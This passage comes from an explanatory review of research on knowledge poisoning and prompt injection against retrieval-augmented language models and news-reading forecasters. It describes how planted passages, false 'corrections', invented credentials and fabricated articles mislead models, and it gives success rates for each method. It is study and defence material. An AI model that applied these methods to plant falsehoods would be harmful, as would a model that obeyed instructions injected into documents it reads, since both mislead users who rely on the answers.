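Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. When a model mentioned the conflict, it was much more likely to keep its own answer. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models pointed out the conflict almost every time for the least plausible documents, but only about 25% of the time for the most plausible. The five tested models provided the plausibility ratings, so experts in these fields might have ranked the documents differently.

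GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

### When the user and the document disagree

A chatbot may have to weigh its own knowledge against claims from both a document and the user. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, they inserted a claim attributed to the user, a document or both. Each claim supported either the right answer or a wrong one.

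They then estimated how much each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by 70. A correct claim from a document multiplied them by 10.5 and one from the user by 7.9, so the user had 0.75 times as much influence as the document. This ratio averaged 0.9 and was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, so most models favoured documents, usually by a small margin.

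The ratio reflects only the effect of correct claims. Models also accepted wrong claims more readily when a document made them. On average, models kept a correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time when a single source contradicted it, but accepted 78% to 90% of corrections. Li, Chu and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of corrections but keeps fewer than half of its correct answers. Between 67% and 96% of the models met this definition, depending on the dataset and the source.

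Training a model as an assistant made it favor documents more. In the Llama family, it lowered the user's relative influence from 1.19 to 0.85, which turned a preference for users into one for documents. When the claims referred to the details of the question instead of merely stating an answer, the user's average relative influence rose to between 0.97 and 0.99, so the preference for documents almost disappeared.

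An earlier experiment found the opposite preference. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six models two versions of a Wikipedia passage with different answers, one from a database and the other in the user's message. A false passage misled the models more often when the user supplied it, up to three times as often in extreme cases. Li, Guo and colleagues call this authority bias. The models were GPT-3.5, Gemma, Mistral, Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2, and a later test on Llama 3 8B gave a similar result.

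The two findings differ on which source models prefer, but the models had different tasks. In the 2025 experiment, the prompt told models to answer only from the supplied text. The user's message also asked them to read the user's passage and answer a question. A model could reasonably take this as a request to answer from that passage, and doing so would look like trust in the user.

The studies also tested different models, though results from the one model they share suggest that model age doesn't fully explain the difference. In the 2026 experiment, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B slightly favoured users on common-sense questions (a ratio of 1.09) and clearly favoured documents on mathematics (0.65). Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models gave more weight to a lookup tool or a reference work than to the user. Recent models therefore seem to favour documents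 when the prompt doesn't favour either source, but the task and the wording can reverse this preference.

### Isolated facts are easier to dislodge

A model that gives the same correct answer every time can still change it when given misleading context. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When misleading context was added, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when other AI agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

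They suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. To test this, they wrote an average of about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and calculated a score:

$$\text{neighbour consistency} = p \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m)^{1/m}$$

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for the m related questions. If a model always answers the main question and four of eight related questions correctly, but gets the other four right half the time, the score is 0.71.

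Xu and colleagues then compared only facts that a model had answered correctly every time, so the differences in scores came from the related questions. They showed each model either a misleading message from another AI agent or a misleading text attributed to a source such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper. The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest.

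| Model | Other agents: high score | Other agents: low score | Texts: high score | Texts: low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The drop was roughly one and a half to two times as large for isolated facts as for well-connected ones, although the models had seemed equally sure of both. This gap persisted in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its answer helped more reliably than asking it to reason first. For low-scoring facts in Qwen3-30B, reconsidering reduced the drop caused by other agents from 28.8% to 16.0%.

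The comparison doesn't prove that related knowledge causes the resistance. Facts related to others the model knows probably also appeared often in the training text, and that alone could make the model less likely to abandon them. Either way, getting the same answer to a repeated question is a poor test of whether the model will keep that answer after reading a misleading document.

### Following a document without believing it

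People asked where Sherlock Holmes lived will say Baker Street without believing that he existed. A model can likewise give a document's answer without treating it as true, so counting final answers cannot show whether the model accepted the document's claim.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came across this difference in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They were trying to make a model believe any false fact in its prompt, so that safety researchers could test behaviour in invented circumstances. They put a false fact in a labelled part of the prompt, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and then asked questions that depended on it, such as how far above sea level Canada's capital is.

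Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B followed the false fact in 30% of responses in one test. Nearly three-quarters of those responses cited the prompt as the source. When the task required using the fact, as in the question about altitude, almost all the responses that followed it cited the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal states with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates the numbers in a model's middle layers into words they make more likely in the output. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. They then trained the model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document. When given a new false fact, the trained model often presented it as its own knowledge, and the lens showed no more signs of falsehood than for a true fact.

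In the main measurement, the untrained model processed answers written by the trained one, so the signs of falsehood could have been a reaction to text it hadn't written. But the results were similar when it was given only the prompt. The main tests used an 8-billion-parameter model, and many of the false facts contradicted things it had learned well. A plausible but wrong dose might not produce the same internal signal.

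In some of the ClashEval failures, the model may therefore have been obeying the prompt rather than changing its belief. The prompts came from popular retrieval software, and GPT-4 followed documents less often when Wu and colleagues encouraged it to use its own judgement. But a user who asks for a dose gets the wrong number in either case, and may get no warning even if the model has noticed the problem. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Chat interfaces often hide that reasoning.

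## How do planted documents corrupt answers built on retrieval?

In the false-document experiments described so far, researchers gave the document directly to the model. A real attacker can usually only put a false document where a retrieval system might find it, which security researchers call *knowledge poisoning*. They usually assume that the attacker can add text to the collection a system searches, but cannot change the search software, the model or the user's question.

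### Two conditions that multiply

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The system must retrieve the planted document for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the answer the attacker wants (the generation condition).

In these experiments, a program called a retriever selects the passages. It converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then passes on the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, usually five. This measures relevance, not truth, so a false passage that addresses the exact question ranks high.

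The attack success rate follows from the two conditions:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved}) + P(\text{not retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{not retrieved})$$

The second product is usually tiny, because a model rarely gives the attacker's particular wrong answer by chance. Suppose a ticket seller plants a page claiming that a free museum charges £18. If the system retrieves the page for 60% of questions about admission, and the model repeats the price in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 48% of the time. Even if the model repeated the price every time the page was retrieved, the attack would succeed only 60% of the time.

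Zou and colleagues showed on one set of questions that planted text usually fails unless it is both retrieved and able to make the model give the false answer. Text that matched the question but contained no false answer almost always reached the model, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. Strings of nonsense characters, optimised only to make a model give the false answer, never reached it and succeeded 2% of the time. Ordinary false passages, with nothing added to help the retriever find them, succeeded 69% of the time because about half of them were on topic enough to be retrieved.

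### Five passages among millions

*PoisonedRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, set the pattern for most later experiments. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds five short passages to the collection. In the main version, the attacker cannot see the collection or use the retriever or the model.

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three standard datasets. Natural Questions (2.7 million passages) contains questions that people typed into Google, HotpotQA (5.2 million) has questions that require combining facts, and MS-MARCO (8.8 million) draws on web pages found by Bing. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

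Five planted passages among millions can corrupt an answer because the model reads only the five passages that the retriever selects. On Natural Questions, 96% of the selected passages were planted, so the model usually had no genuine passage to weigh against them. The headline success rates therefore show that the attack works, but reveal little about how models handle conflicting evidence.

In a test that is more informative on that point, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were planted and left the rest genuine. The table shows the attack success rate in percent when PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

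| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A single planted passage beat four genuine ones about half the time, but genuine passages do not always answer the question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 Natural Questions searches with no planted text. In most of them, fewer than three of the five passages were relevant. The planted passage may therefore often have competed with only one or two relevant passages.

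Retrieving more passages weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the system retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, only about a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

### When one document is enough

Planting five passages for every question takes effort and makes the attack easier to notice, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed only one. On Natural Questions, a single *PoisonedRAG* passage succeeded 52% to 69% of the time against four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. Their method, CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as a correction of an outdated one, succeeded 85% to 97% of the time.

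*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduces a second single-document method, AuthChain. The planted document covers every part of the question and claims the backing of a recognised institution. Across six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate was 87% on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions. The experimenters also tested the document's two features separately, which helps show the effect of the two conditions. The table gives results for GPT-4o on Natural Questions. The last column divides the success rate by the retrieval rate, on the assumption that a document has no effect unless the system retrieves it.

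| Single planted document | Retrieved (%) | Attack success (%) | Success when retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* passage | 97 | 44 | 45 |
| Covers every part of the question | 93 | 64 | 69 |
| Claims institutional backing | 65 | 48 | 74 |
| Both features (AuthChain) | 94 | 81 | 86 |

Planted documents that claimed institutional backing succeeded much less often overall than those that fully covered the question, mainly because the retriever selected them less often. When GPT-4o did read them, the documents claiming institutional backing were slightly more persuasive.

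Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. A single *PoisonedRAG* passage succeeded against GPT-4o on MS-MARCO 25% of the time in *One Shot Dominance* and 61% of the time in the experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, although both experiments used the same retriever and retrieved five passages.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted one document written as a story of how the accepted answer had changed. This attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, but the four models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The collections were also small, with fewer than 130 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, so the planted documents competed with far fewer passages than they would in a collection of millions.

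In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with five planted passages per question. The attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time against GPT-5 and 16% against DeepSeek-V3.2, but in every case a filter had first removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages that the system retrieved. These figures mostly measure the filter and don't show how the models would do without it.

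An attacker can still meet the generation condition with recent models. When Luo, Rath and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and other models a plausible false article, the models usually adopted its answer. This result doesn't establish how often such an article would reach a model or what else the model would read alongside it.

### Why does the model give way?

Planted documents corrupt answers partly because they address the question directly, which helps them get retrieved and also makes them persuasive. Wan and colleagues found that models were more easily convinced by a paragraph that stated which question it addressed. A genuine page may mention the answer only in passing. Planted passages are also fluent, because a language model wrote them, and Zou and colleagues could not reliably separate them from genuine ones by how unusual their wording was.

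Covering the whole question in one document also helps true claims. *One Shot Dominance* rewrote genuine documents to do this and mixed them with an equal number of false ones. The average accuracy of three GPT models rose from 80% to 88%. The models were responding to how well a document fitted the question, whether or not the document was true.

Invented credentials have a larger effect and can overcome both a model's own knowledge and a majority of true documents. The experimenters took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer unaided and changed the answers in genuine documents to false ones. They added recent dates and claims of institutional backing to some of these documents. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the false answer.

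| Share of documents that were true | Plain false document (%) | With invented credentials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9 | 55.5 |
| 67% | 7.6 | 43.5 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 46.1 |

When true documents outnumbered false ones by three to one, GPT-4o almost never accepted false claims that lacked credentials but accepted nearly half of those with invented credentials. A language model added the credentials and may also have made the documents clearer or more relevant, so the credentials may not explain the whole difference.

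Presenting a falsehood as a correction, as CorruptRAG does, has a similar effect. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added more true passages to what the model read, the success rate of a single *PoisonedRAG* passage fell from 69% to 14%, but that of a CorruptRAG passage fell only from 97% to 80%.

Bayes' rule helps explain the difference. Suppose three independent pages report that a museum is free, and each is right 80% of the time. Their combined likelihood ratio is 4³, or 64 to 1 in favour of free entry. If both answers were equally likely at first, a single page reporting a charge would outweigh them only if its source were right more than 98% of the time.

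Now suppose the page reports that the museum began charging last week, and the other three pages are older. They would describe entry as free whether or not the museum had just started charging, so they provide almost no evidence against the new claim. The answer now depends on how often museums introduce charges and how much to trust the new page. A genuine announcement would have the same effect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) point out in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that an attack written as an update looks like a legitimate restatement of the facts.

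This defence of the model works for admission charges, which can change from year to year, but not for most of the questions in these experiments. The composer of the *Mission: Impossible* theme cannot change, so a correction would mean that everyone had been wrong until now, which is very improbable and calls for an excellent source. A model that accepts both kinds of correction equally easily fails to account for how likely each one was beforehand.

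Planted passages can also support one another. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave each planted passage a different style and line of support, and used one passage to question the evidence for the true answer. Against Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this attack matched or beat earlier ones in most configurations. Its advantage was largest against defences that look for groups of similar passages or for contradictions. Varied passages look like the work of separate authors, and as Bara proved, a reader cannot in general tell from the text of reports whether their evidence is independent.

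### False facts and hidden orders

A planted document can also contain instructions, such as to ignore everything else and give a certain answer. This is called *prompt injection*. It can produce the same false answer as knowledge poisoning, but it works by getting the model to obey text that has no authority over it. In knowledge poisoning, the model believes text that it was supposed to use as evidence.

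Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved documents without making it much less useful. But a model that ignored every factual claim in those documents would gain nothing from retrieval, so developers cannot prevent planted falsehoods the same way.

Defences against one attack can therefore miss the other. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to detect malicious text in the Natural Questions experiment, it caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages. It also flagged 20% of the genuine passages in the CorruptRAG test, so a flagged passage was less likely to be planted than an unflagged one. Telling the answering model not to follow instructions in the documents reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 78% to 63%, but left CorruptRAG's at 92% to 94%.

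Zou and colleagues found that prompt injection succeeded less often than planting false facts on all three datasets (62% against 97% on Natural Questions). The retriever also selected fewer of the passages containing injected instructions, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the models were less likely to follow an instruction than to accept a false fact.

The design of the retrieval system also affects the two attacks differently. Some systems first extract people, places and events from their documents, build a network of how they are related, and answer from that network. An order contains few such relations, so it tends to be left out of the network. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that conventional poisoning also worked much less well on these systems, with success rates falling by up to 80%. They had more success with an invented history that connected the false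 claim to established facts.

### Did the model believe the false answer?

Most of these experiments use an automatic check that counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response warns that it is false. When GPT-4 read a planted passage about the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, it answered that John Williams wrote the music in an alternate universe but Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in this one. The check counted this as a successful attack. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues found a success rate of 97% by this check and 92% when people judged the answers.

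The problem may be greater with newer models, which often give longer answers. In one test by Jiao and colleagues, 99% of GPT-5's responses contained the right answer and 13% contained the attacker's false one. At least 12% must have contained both, and some of those may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it. Chen, Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the response contains the false answer and omits the right one.

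The prompts also encouraged models to follow the documents. Zou and colleagues told each model to answer from the supplied passages, and to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there. Some models may have been following instructions without accepting the planted claim, as Qwen3-8B often did when Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in its prompt.

### What would an attacker on the open web need?

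Nearly all the questions in these experiments have one short, settled answer. Zou and colleagues warn that attackers could also bias product recommendations or spread false claims that a company is facing bankruptcy. These topics may be easier to attack if few genuine pages discuss them and harder if many do, so success on trivia questions doesn't show how well such attacks would work.

The experiments also guarantee that the planted text enters the collection. This is realistic for an employee who can edit a company's internal documents, and perhaps for some public sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. On the open web, an attacker would need a search engine to index her page and rank it above established ones. The retrievers in these experiments compare only the text of the question and the passage, while commercial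 search engines also use signals such as links from other sites. The page would also have to stay online and unchallenged until somebody asked the question.

She would also have to anticipate the question, though not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question from the original planted passages, the retriever still selected 93% of them. The attack was less reliable against an agent that wrote its own search queries, succeeding 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three datasets. AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% after three rounds of related discussion.

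Some attackers try to influence whole topics instead of single questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks, 42 of which mainly involve planting content before retrieval. Thirty-one of the 64 papers describe attacks on questions or records that the attacker cannot list in advance.

For the open web, the formula needs another factor, the probability that a search engine indexes the page. Suppose that a search engine indexes half of an attacker's pages, that an indexed page reaches the model for 5% of relevant questions, and that the model then adopts its claim 90% of the time. The overall success rate is about 2%. That would be a poor result for an attacker targeting one question, but it might satisfy one who can generate thousands of pages cheaply or who targets a question that millions of people ask.

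## Can models tell true reports of new events from invented ones?

When a document reports an event from after a model's training cutoff, the model cannot check the claim against what it learned in training. Lai and Huang found that false passages about such events misled each of the five models they tested at least 80% of the time. But a model that rejected every unfamiliar report could never learn about new events, so the important question is whether it believes true reports more readily than invented ones.

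Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied this in forecasting systems that read the news. Their attacker knows only the forecasting question and can only publish an article before the system makes its forecast.

### One invented article

The experiment used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on sports, politics and economic figures. For each question, a language model wrote a realistic report of an invented event that favoured one answer. Web searches and a human reviewer checked that no such event had occurred. The five forecasting models were GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. All the news involved was from 2026, and without documents, none of the models could answer any of about 20 questions about events that year.

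In the main test, each model read the invented article followed by four genuine passages. Zhang and Stadie counted how many of the forecasts that had originally opposed the article switched to agree with it. On the share-price questions, an average of 82% switched across the three models used throughout, and the rates for all five models ranged from 75% to 97%. On the prediction-market questions, the average was 74%. Forecasts also vary by chance, but simply running the system again reversed only 17% of the share-price forecasts.

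Any new document might change a forecast, so the experimenters also put a genuine article that the system had not retrieved in the same position. It changed 22% of share-price decisions, compared with 64% for an invented article. On the prediction markets, the figures were 17% and 52%. The genuine article had about a third of the effect, so merely adding a document was not the main reason the invented articles changed forecasts.

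This control doesn't show that models trust invented news more than genuine news. The invented articles reported dramatic events chosen to settle the question, while the genuine ones reported whatever had happened that fortnight. The experiment did not include a true report of an equally dramatic event, which might have changed just as many forecasts.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar weakness in forecasters built on small open models. A single invented article flipped 56% of the forecasts it could have flipped from one side of 50% to the other. Real news that pointed the wrong way also misled these forecasters badly. The invented articles had the same effect whether they were attributed to major news agencies or to obscure sites. However, the system condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting, so the publisher's name may never have reached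 the final step.

### Thorough searches find the article

In the tests so far, the model always received the invented article. Zhang and Stadie also added the article to an archive of real news and let each system search as usual. Four simple systems, which retrieve five passages for each question, found it in only 2% to 4% of runs on the share-price questions. A fifth system, which also matches keywords and re-ranks the results, found it in 15%.

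They then rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten AI agents run their own searches and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent runs, each with its own searches. On 60 share-price questions, at least one agent in the AIA Forecaster found the invented article 88% of the time, and at least one run of the Grok system found it 90% of the time. Running many differently worded searches turns up articles that a single search would miss, including invented ones.

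This affected the final forecasts on the politics questions. The simple system with keyword matching found the article in 33% of runs and reversed 31% of opposing forecasts. The AIA Forecaster found it in 98% and reversed 63%, and the Grok system found it in 97% and reversed 74%. On the share-price questions, the reversal rates were much closer, at 33% for the simple system, 33% for the AIA Forecaster and 41% for the Grok system. Most of the simple system's reversals on those questions were due to chance.

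The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and the rebuilt systems had no access to the live web. An invented article would compete with far more pages on the live web, so 90% is probably too high for a single page on an unknown site.

### A signal without a usable threshold

The models may have followed the invented articles because they could not recognise them as invented. To test this, Zhang and Stadie showed models each passage from 195 of the five-passage sets on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The table compares the answers with how often the same models had followed the invented articles. A dash means that they give no result for that model.

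| Model | Share-price forecasts reversed (%) | Market forecasts reversed (%) | Invented articles flagged (%) | Genuine passages flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 97 | 74 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 87 | 77 | 100 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83 | 73 | 100 | 53 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75 | 73 | 92 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | – | 100 | 68 |

Overall, the models flagged 98% of the invented articles and 46% of the genuine passages, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If one article in a hundred were invented, a flagged article would have a 2% chance of being invented. A forecaster that discarded everything it flagged would lose nearly half of its real news.

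The models did much better when told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Guessing among only the passages they had flagged in their yes-or-no answers would be right a little over 40% of the time, so their choices drew on more information than those answers contain.

One explanation is that the models rate invented articles as more suspicious than genuine ones, but their threshold for answering "yes" is too low. A model needs a threshold to judge a single passage, but to pick one out of five it only needs to find the most suspicious. Seeing the five passages together may also have helped, since a model could detect that one of them didn't fit with the rest.

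A forecaster cannot use the same method, because it doesn't know how many of its articles are false. Usually none are, so picking the most suspicious one would flag a genuine article. A developer could instead have the model score how suspicious each article is, and choose a threshold using recent articles known to be real. Suppose the threshold flagged 90% of invented articles and 5% of genuine ones. If one article in a hundred were invented, a flagged article would have about a 15% chance of being false. That would justify another search or a smaller update, but not discarding the article.

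The signal also seems to depend more on how an article reads than on whether the event happened. When Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in a genuine article, a filter based on the same question caught only 35% of the altered versions. A threshold tuned to catch wholly invented articles would miss most such articles.

A good threshold for distrust helps only if the model acts on its suspicions. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models separate false notices from legitimate ones, how readily they express distrust, and what they then do. Five models rated the trustworthiness of false notices, such as demands for payment, and a user then asked them to carry out the instructions in those notices. Depending on the model, they complied with 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Some of this may be obedience to the user, but improving a model's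 ability to spot false notices did not reliably make its actions safer.

The forecasters rarely expressed doubt, even though their prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically. The simple system gave the invented event as a reason for its forecast in 95% of its explanations and questioned whether the event was real in only 6%. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did better, noting in 29% of runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

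### Two invented stories that disagree

An attacker might also publish two articles that point in opposite directions, to make a forecast too uncertain to use. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 share-price questions. They expected the models to hedge by forecasting a change too small to act on, defined as less than 0.5 percentage points over one day or 1.5 over five days.

The models did the opposite. Without any invented articles, 68% of forecasts were too small to act on. With two opposed invented articles, only 31% were too small, about the same as with one. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large as the original. Forecasts matched the direction of the attacker's main article 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

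In one case, GLM-5.3 Flash originally forecast that Texas Instruments shares would rise 0.6% over five days. It then read that the company had won an $18.5 billion contract from Apple and that the US government was suing it for $2.3 billion. It forecast a 4.0% rise when the contract came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit came first.

A large forecast could be reasonable if one story were much more important than the other, and on average the content of the articles mattered more than their order. But no rule for weighing evidence justifies a 10.5-point difference from swapping the order of the same two articles. 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction. The models had to answer with a single number and no range, which left little room to express uncertainty, though they could have chosen a number near zero.

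*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in advice on health, finance and technical safety. Models that acknowledged contradictory documents were no more likely to give a safe recommendation. The models were older and mostly small, and the automated judges agreed poorly with people, so the study supports the general pattern but not any exact rate.

### Why average accuracy hides the harm

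A company that monitored only how often its forecasts were right might never notice the attack. On the share-price questions, the forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the invented article and 52% with it. The attacker's chosen direction turned out to be wrong on 87 questions and right on 96. On the first group, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. On the second, it rose from 46% to 86%. The average is therefore

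$$\frac{87 \times 14.9 + 96 \times 86.0}{183} = 52.2\%$$

The forecasts had become right mostly when the attacker was. Anyone who traded on them would, in effect, be making the attacker's bets.

The average stayed level partly because the original forecasts were no better than a coin flip, so they had no accuracy to lose. The average does get worse when a skilled forecaster faces an attacker who always argues against it. Lu and Zhang ran such a test, planting five articles per question and measuring the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Their best forecaster's score rose from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

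### How often do models reject real news?

How often models mistake real news for fake varies greatly between models and tests. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real articles and asked whether each was real or fake. The articles included 1,421 on celebrity gossip and 379 on harder news, such as court cases.

| Model | Real gossip judged fake (%) | Real hard news judged fake (%) |
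|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The low rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are hard to interpret without the share of fake articles each model caught, which Lai gives only for DeepSeek-V3.2 (51%). DeepSeek is therefore about 2.9 times as likely to call a piece of gossip fake when it is fake as when it is real, a likelihood ratio not much better than that of a flag in Zhang and Stadie's test.

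Lai read 85 of the explanations for these false alarms. About a third were based on the idea that claims about private life are impossible to verify, and a quarter on a general distrust of entertainment journalism. Rewriting 50 gossip articles in a sober style did not help, and GPT-5.2 labeled more of them fake afterwards. Telling DeepSeek that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment news corrected half of its false alarms without reducing the number of fakes it caught. The same instruction made little difference to GPT-5.2's results.

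The articles came from a dataset released in 2020, so many of these stories may have been in the models' training data. That may be why Gemini 3 Flash rejected 1% of genuine articles here, while the later Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 53% of genuine passages about events that could not have been in its training data. The two tests also differed in their wording and in the kinds of news they used.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares performance on claims from before and after the cutoff, although its seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. The models judged the claims without any documents and could answer "unknown". The F1 score measures how well a model identifies both true and false claims, with 100 meaning no mistakes. GPT-4o scored 70 on claims from before 2024 and 49 on claims from 2025, where its verdicts were essentially unrelated to the truth. Claude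 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 73 to 64. GPT-4o answered "unknown" more often on the recent claims (29%, up from 8%), but not often enough to offset its missing knowledge. The recent claims may also have been harder in other ways.

Access to web search raised GPT-4o's overall score from 65 to 84. That gain overstates the benefit of search, because Yang and colleagues used it only on claims the model had first got wrong, so a misleading page could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

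Some newer models can withhold judgement when evidence is missing. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judged claims about events in November 2025 as real, fake or ambiguous. When models saw only evidence from at least three days before the event, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of claims. GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time with this early evidence, and 77% of the time with later evidence, when most claims had a definite answer. Llama-3.3-70B was right only 24% of the time with the early evidence because it kept giving definite verdicts. GPT-5.2 might still believe an invented report, because doubting a detailed article that seems to provide evidence is harder than recognising that there is none.

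### What should a reader do with one unconfirmed report?

Some unconfirmed reports are true. Lai gives the example of the gossip site TMZ, which reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A reader who rejected every report until it was confirmed would have been wrong during that time. Chatbots make a similar mistake when they deny real events.

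In one of Zhang and Stadie's examples, the Grok system first forecast that Disney shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After finding an invented report that US regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion, it forecast a fall of 2.4%. Suppose that 90% of reports this dramatic from unknown outlets are genuine. A sensible reader would look for other coverage. If the fine is invented, there will be none. If it is real, suppose the chance of finding none is 50% on the first day but only 5% three days later. Finding none would reduce the probability that the fine is real to 82% on the first day and 31% three days later.

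Now suppose that the shares would fall 3.5% if the fine were real and rise 1.4% if it were not. The best forecast is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

- on the first day: 0.82 × (−3.5) + 0.18 × 1.4 = −2.6%
- on the third day: 0.31 × (−3.5) + 0.69 × 1.4 = −0.1%

Zhang and Stadie's measure would count both as reversals, although the reader on the third day thinks the report is probably false and forecasts almost no change. A high reversal rate is therefore weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems. The invented report of Disney's fine was also dated the same day as the forecast, when a lack of other coverage is little evidence that a report is false. Following such a report can be reasonable, especially for a simple system that cannot search again.

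A system that can search again but gains nothing from doing so is harder to defend. When the AIA Forecaster ran its own searches, its supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those 15, it moved the forecast towards the invented article, which the supervisor's searches had returned each time.

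## Why do models sometimes deny events that really happened?

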